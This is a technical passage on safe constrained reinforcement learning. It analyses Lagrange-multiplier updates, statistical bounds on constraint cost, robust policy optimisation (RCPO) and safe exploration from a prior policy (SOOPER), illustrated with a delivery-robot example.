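Fixed multipliers λ from 0.3 to 1,000 were tested on training tasks. The cap is the largest λ up to which the average final return stayed above 75% of the return with λ = 0. It was 1 in DarkRoom, a grid world, 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant.

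A rule of this kind can set the cap below the optimal multiplier. Suppose an engineer applied it to the delivery robot and tested λ = 0.3, 1 and 3. At 0.3 and 1, the lobby scores highest and the robot makes 10 deliveries. At 3, it takes the corridor and makes 6, or 60% of the original return, so the rule sets the cap at 1. But λ⋆ is 2, so the robot takes the lobby every day and never meets its budget. The rule fails because it limits how much return the robot can lose, while the theory needs a cap high enough to enforce the constraint however much return is lost.

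In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, the average λ on training tasks peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap. The cap therefore did not limit λ on average, although it may have done so in individual deployments.

A higher multiplier also did not always mean lower cost. Kwon and colleagues ran the same trained models with the adaptive multiplier and with λ held at zero, which isolates the multiplier's effect. The adaptive multiplier lowered mean cost in four of the five environments. In Ant, it raised mean cost from 3.54 to 4.08 per episode, even though it reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4%. The average excess over the budget, counting episodes within budget as zero, rose from 1.56 to 2.23, so the violations that remained were larger on average.

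Most of the increase in cost came from one of three training seeds. The cost may have risen because ĉ predicts cost only for the next step. Kwon and colleagues prove that raising λ never raises the expected *predicted* cost for a given history, but an action with a low predicted cost can still lead to high-cost states later. The comparison shows that the multiplier raised the cost in Ant, but it does not test this explanation.

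### Excessive caution

Lagrangian training can also produce policies that are safe but earn little reward. OmniSafe warns that a large starting value or step size for λ can lead to low reward, while small values can lead to constraint violations. These tuning problems can arise even if every assumption about the function class holds.

High costs early in training have a similar effect. Suppose the untrained robot averages 10 collisions a day for 20 days, with a budget of 2 a day and a step size of 0.1. Starting from zero, λ rises to 16. The robot then learns to take the corridor, which is 1 collision a day under budget, so λ falls by 0.1 a day and takes 140 days to return to its optimal value of 2. If the corridor were only 0.1 under budget, the return would take 1,400 days.

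Spoor and colleagues use two limits per task, which comes close to testing this effect of the Slater margin. But they compare performance at the end of training and do not measure how long λ takes to recover from its early peak.

Low reward can also have other causes. In *GUARD*, Lagrangian methods earned little reward on robot-arm tasks, while hierarchical methods did well on both reward and safety. Safe and successful behaviour was evidently possible in those tasks, so the safety requirement itself does not explain the low reward. The Lagrangian learner may have kept λ too high, or may have failed to find that behaviour at any λ.

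### Differences between seeds

Some runs can be well over the cost limit even when the average is near it. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, one of the automatic updates tested by Spoor and colleagues ended with an average cost of 16.8 and a standard deviation of 28.3. Ten runs with the same average and costs between 0 and 25 could not have a standard deviation above about 12. If the reported standard deviation measures variation between seeds, at least one run must have ended above the limit.

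Their fixed-λ runs help narrow down why the cost varies between runs. Automatic updates made the final costs more alike on the running tasks with a limit of 400, where the standard deviation of the cost was between 25 and 191, compared with between 199 and 428 for a fixed λ. All fixed-λ runs on a task used the same constant λ, so differences in how λ changed cannot explain their spread.

Inexact policy optimisation could cause the remaining spread, with some seeds getting stuck at poor policies. But some spread would appear even with a perfect planning oracle. At λ = 2 the lobby and the corridor score equally, so five of ten robots could have 3 collisions each and the other five 1 each, averaging exactly 2. Comparing the Lagrangian scores of individual runs at the same λ would distinguish the two explanations, because the scores would be equal in a tie but would differ if some runs had failed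 to find the best response.

### A learned cost in language-model training

Safe RLHF applies the Lagrangian method to language models. Human annotators judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of responses separately. One neural network learns from the helpfulness judgments and supplies the reward, while another learns from the harmlessness judgments and supplies the cost. Fine-tuning maximises the reward under a limit on the cost, using a multiplier to adjust the balance between them.

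The λ update can use measured costs in a simulator, but here every cost is a prediction, so the update has the same weakness as in the two-action problem with a biased critic. If the cost model underestimates the harm of some kind of response, λ stays too low, and the training objective favours those responses whenever annotators also find them helpful. Scoring more responses with the same cost model would not reveal the error, but new human judgments of the fine-tuned model's responses could, because they don't depend on the cost model.

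## Guarantees a trained network can have without these assumptions

An engineer can bound the average constraint cost during Lagrangian training from the recorded values of the multiplier λ, and can bound the finished policy's cost by running it on new episodes. Neither bound requires assumptions about the networks. Guaranteeing that every episode is safe during learning, or that the policy stays safe when the environment changes, requires further assumptions, mostly about the environment.

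### A bound from the record of λ

Suppose each round of training measures the average cost Ĉₖ of that round's episodes and sets

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(Ĉₖ − b)),

with no upper cap. Taking the maximum with zero can only raise the result, so η(Ĉₖ − b) ≤ λₖ₊₁ − λₖ. As in the example of the circling policy, adding up K rounds leaves only the net change in λ, and dividing by ηK gives

(1/K)·Σₖ (Ĉₖ − b) ≤ (final λ − initial λ)/(ηK).

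With η = 0.01, 500 rounds and λ rising from 0 to 2, the measured cost exceeds the limit by at most 2/(0.01 × 500) = 0.4 units per episode on average. If λ is still 2 after 5,000 rounds, the bound is 0.04. The derivation does not involve the critics, the function class or how the policy changes between rounds.

The same inequality holds for any stretch of training. If λ moves from 1.9 to 2 over the last 100 rounds, the measured cost in those rounds exceeds the limit by at most 0.1 on average. This helps explain why automatic updates to λ often bring a network's average cost close to its limit late in training. The bound is more useful as an explanation than as a measurement, because an engineer who has logged the costs can average them directly.

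*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) proves a general version for gradient descent with a constant step size. The average gradient tends to zero if and only if the iterates grow slowly compared with the number of rounds. For λ, the gradient is the budget minus the cost. The paper stresses that this property does not imply low regret. Likewise, satisfying the bound on λ does not guarantee good task performance, since a delivery robot can satisfy it by never leaving its charger.

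### The same sum in queueing

The argument is familiar from queue control. If collisions are jobs arriving at a server and the budget is the number of jobs it can clear each day, the backlog rises and falls exactly as λ/η does. A small backlog means total arrivals have not exceeded total capacity by much.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, apply this idea to a constrained *bandit*, a problem in which choices do not affect later rounds. Their virtual queue Q follows

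Q ← max(0, Q + overspend + εₜ),

where εₜ tightens the budget by an amount that shrinks as 1/√t. Dividing Q by a number that grows as √t gives λ. Summing the updates shows that the total overspend is at most Q minus the sum of the εₜ.

As in other primal-dual methods, Slater's condition limits how fast the multiplier grows. Q therefore grows only as √t, and the tightening eventually offsets this growth. With one constraint and costs between −1 and 1, the bound on expected cumulative violation reaches zero after about 38,000 rounds for a margin of 1, and after about 26 million rounds for a margin of 0.1.

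The learner in this bandit sees the cost of every action before it chooses, so it needs no cost model. When costs appear only after the choice, Liu, Shi and colleagues assume they are linear in known features. Only the summing step carries over to a neural network without further assumptions. Keeping λ small still requires a policy that lowers its cost when λ rises.

### Where the bound on λ stops helping

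The bound applies to the signed average of the constraint violation over training. A robot that alternates between a lobby policy and a corridor policy during training has an average violation of zero, but its last policy may still be the lobby one, which exceeds the limit.

Measured costs also contain sampling noise. Suppose each of the 500 rounds runs 20 episodes, with episode costs between 0 and 1,000. A version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows the policy to change between rounds shows, with 95% confidence, that the average expected cost exceeds the average measured cost by at most

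1,000·√(ln 20/(2 × 10,000)) ≈ 12.2.

This worst-case allowance is about 30 times the 0.4 from the record of λ.

If λ keeps growing, the bound does not shrink. Suppose the budget is 2 collisions and the best policy the network can represent averages 2.1. With η = 0.01, λ then grows by at least 0.001 per round on average, and the bound never settles below 0.1.

Many implementations also change the update in ways that break the inequality.

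| How the algorithm sets λ | What the bound covers |
|---|---|
| Plain update from measured cost | Measured cost |
| Plain update with an upper cap | Measured cost, if λ never reaches the cap |
| PID control | Measured cost, using the integral term and its gain in place of λ and η, if that term has no upper cap |
| ADRC | Nothing |
| Adam | Nothing |
| Plain update from a critic's estimate | Estimated cost only, so a biased critic can hide a steady violation |

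Once λ reaches its cap, it stops rising when costs exceed the budget, so it no longer reflects the total excess. Kwon and colleagues update λ from measured episode costs during deployment, when the network's weights are fixed. The bound would then apply to the deployed system, which is more useful than a bound on a training run. But they cap λ, and they state that their method does not guarantee that the budget is met.

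The ADRC controller of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues computes λ from a moving cost target and an estimated disturbance, so the change in λ does not equal the accumulated excess of cost over the limit. They also divide the policy objective by 1 + λ, but that alone would not break this equality, because it does not alter the λ update.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a variant of PPO-Lagrangian that updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. Adam's first step has size η whether the cost is 50 over the limit or 0.5 over, and later steps depend on running averages, so changes in λ don't reliably reflect the total excess. For example, if an optimiser always moved λ by exactly η, up or down, one round at 30 over the limit and one at 1 under would return λ to its starting value, although the cost averaged 14.5 over the limit.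 An engineer who uses Adam can keep a separate running total of Ĉₖ − b.

### Testing the finished policy

To bound the cost of the policy that will be deployed, the engineer can freeze its weights and run N new, independent episodes. If episode costs lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − p

C(π) ≤ measured average + M·√(ln(1/p)/(2N)).

With M = 1,000, N = 10,000 and p = 0.05, the margin is again about 12.2, but it now applies to a single known policy. The margin holds for any network, however badly its critics fit.

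For a typical benchmark budget of 25, the policy passes only if its measured average is at most 12.8. Reducing this margin of 12.2 to 1 would take about 1.5 million episodes. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is 1.5 billion steps, compared with 35 million in each training run by Spoor and colleagues.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the costs, while an empirical Bernstein bound also uses their measured standard deviation. If that is 30, the Bernstein bound gives a margin of about 1.7 from the same 10,000 episodes. The engineer can also test the share of episodes whose cost exceeds 25. Because that share lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's margin for it is only 1.2 percentage points.

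The test episodes must not influence the choice of policy. An engineer who tests 20 saved policies and deploys whichever passes has to divide p by 20, which raises Hoeffding's margin from 12.2 to 17.3.

Rare, severe events are harder to rule out. An accident that happens once in 10,000 episodes has a 37% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000 episodes. Seeing none shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to about 300 accidents in a million deployed episodes. If such an accident has a cost of 1,000,000, a rate of one in 10,000 adds 100 to the mean cost. M must then be at least 1,000,000, which raises Hoeffding's margin to about 12,200.

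The guarantee also applies only to the environment that produced the episodes. Suppose the real building has a fault, absent from the simulator, that gives the robot a 1 in 10,000 chance at every step of getting stuck in a hazard zone. Once stuck, it incurs a cost of 1 per step until the end of the episode. Over 1,000 steps, this adds about 48 to the mean cost, nearly twice the budget, and running more simulated episodes would not reveal it.

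### Training against a range of environments

Robust constrained reinforcement learning replaces the single environment with a set of possible ones, and requires the policy to meet its budget in the worst of them. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, developed an algorithm for this problem called robust constrained policy optimization, or RCPO. It has no multiplier, because strong duality may fail when the transitions can vary. Each iteration has three parts:

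1. It searches for the transitions that are worst for the current policy's reward, and separately for those that are worst for its cost.
2. It improves the worst-case reward while keeping the new policy close to the old one. The average KL divergence, a measure of the difference between their action probabilities, may be at most δ.
3. It moves the result to the nearest policy that appears to meet the worst-case budget.

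The theorem assumes that the search finds transitions whose reward and cost values are within ε of the true worst case. If the current policy meets the budget, the next policy's worst-case violation is at most

ε + (D/(1 − γ))·(3√|A|/(1 − γ)² + 2γα/(1 − γ))·√(δ/2).

Here |A| is the number of actions, D measures how much the state frequencies can differ between environments, and α is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. A second theorem covers the case where the current policy already violates the constraint.

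This bound applies to each new policy, including the last, so safe iterations cannot offset unsafe ones. The search error ε appears in it only once and is not multiplied by any factor for the dimension or horizon. But with γ = 0.99, four actions, D = 1 and δ = 0.01, the other term exceeds 400,000, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 100. Reducing that term to 1 requires δ below 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

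Sun and colleagues write that a large enough neural network can satisfy the assumption about ε for continuous states. Some setting of the weights then probably describes the worst case well, but gradient descent may not find it. The assumption therefore resembles a planning oracle, applied to the environment instead of the policy. The code also replaces the policy steps with linear and quadratic approximations around the current weights, which the theorem does not cover.

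RCPO met the constraint throughout training in three small tabular problems. The four other methods violated it in two of them, a gambling problem and a grid of slippery ice, but met it in the third.

The only experiment with neural networks was Point Gather, a simulated robot task. Under added Gaussian noise, RCPO earned more reward than three non-robust methods, and its trained policy satisfied the constraint. The result is encouraging but does not test the theorem, because random noise is not the worst environment in a set and the robot's continuous actions make |A| in the bound infinite.

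### Exploring from a safe policy

Another response to a changed environment is to keep learning in it, starting from a cautious policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) does this with an algorithm called SOOPER, whose cautious policy, or prior, comes from a simulator or recorded data.

SOOPER learns a model of the environment and estimates the model's uncertainty. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior. If the sum reaches the budget, it follows the prior instead. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 2 collisions and has had 1 by noon. If the pessimistic estimate for entering the lobby and then driving cautiously is 1.2 more, the total would be 2.2, so the robot follows the prior.

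The safety theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. This does not depend on how the new policy was trained, so that policy can be any network. The assumptions concern the environment, the model and the prior:

- The noise in the transitions is Gaussian.
- The transitions, reward and cost change gradually with the state and action, at rates with known limits.
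- The transition function belongs to a known class of smooth functions and has a known limit on its complexity.
- The model's error never exceeds a known multiple of its reported uncertainty, at any state and action.
- From every state, the prior incurs no more cost than the optimal policy.

The last condition is hard to meet because SOOPER hands control to the prior policy in places that policy might never have visited. A policy that learned to drive safely in the back corridor may drive badly in the middle of the lobby.

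SOOPER trains the new policy inside the learned model, where an episode ends whenever the prior would take over. The policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. This rewards safe behavior that earns more than the prior, and it turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one without a multiplier.

The regret bound over N episodes is of order Γ^3.5·√N, where Γ measures how much can be learned about the transitions from the data. The bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). Γ grows this slowly for very smooth function classes but may not for rougher ones.

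In the code, several neural networks trained on the same data replace the theoretical model, and their disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. The networks can agree and all be wrong, in which case the cost estimate is not pessimistic enough where caution is needed. A learned critic estimates the prior's pessimistic cost, so the problems of bootstrapped targets apply again. The benchmark costs also violate a continuity assumption, because they jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard zone.

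SOOPER nevertheless kept the measured average cost within its limit throughout training, both on five simulated tasks with altered dynamics and on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs on the car, it roughly doubled the prior's reward. It also stayed safe in simulation when Wendl and colleagues added uniform noise to the actions, which violates the assumption of Gaussian noise.

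Wendl and colleagues averaged each simulated cost over 128 episodes unless they stated otherwise. For costs between 0 and 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 108 with 128 episodes, so these averages support the method but don't certify any of the policies.

In ablations on a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, more pessimism made the policy meet its limit more reliably but earn less reward. Wendl and colleagues also combined the takeover rule with CRPO, the multiplier-free method for constrained problems. The combination remained safe but learned more slowly. The takeover rule therefore appears to provide most of the safety, while the training inside the model appears to provide most of the reward.

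### Design rules or conditions nobody can check

One argument for the theory is that it supplies design rules for networks its theorems do not cover. Tightening the budget offsets errors in the measured or estimated cost. Pessimistic cost estimates keep a learner away from places where it has little data. With separate critics for reward and cost, no single network has to represent a combination that changes with λ. Wendl and colleagues present their race-car results as evidence that their theory carries over to the real world.

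The argument against taking rules from these theorems is that nobody can check their conditions in a deployed network. An engineer can compare a model's uncertainty with its errors on recorded data, but the safety theorem requires the uncertainty to be valid in states the robot has not visited. They also can't measure RCPO's ε, because it is the distance to a worst case they haven't found. Without these quantities, the theorems give no number for the violation, so a rule taken from them is only a suggestion.

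The theorems also do not determine which rule to follow, since Ghosh and colleagues subtract the exploration bonus from the cost, Kitamura and colleagues add it, and both have proofs. Adding the bonus makes the cost estimate pessimistic and relies on a known safe policy, so an engineer who uses this method should also include such a policy as a fallback.

The theory also doesn't determine the size of a correction. In an experiment on assigning hospital patients to wards, Liu, Shi and colleagues tightened the constraints by 1/√t, less than half of what their theorem prescribes even for a single constraint. The violations still fell to zero within 54 rounds.

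The evidence for the three rules is uneven. SOOPER's ablation varies pessimism directly, but only on one task. The hospital experiment uses tightening but does not compare it with an untightened version. The argument for separate critics applies mainly to small networks.

Some conditions can be checked in practice. Running fresh episodes of a cautious policy in a simulator can establish a lower bound on the Slater margin, and the training log records whether λ reached its cap. Model calibration is harder to check. One could test how much it matters by withholding data from part of a simulated building, so that the networks agree on a wrong prediction there, and measuring whether SOOPER still hands over control in time.
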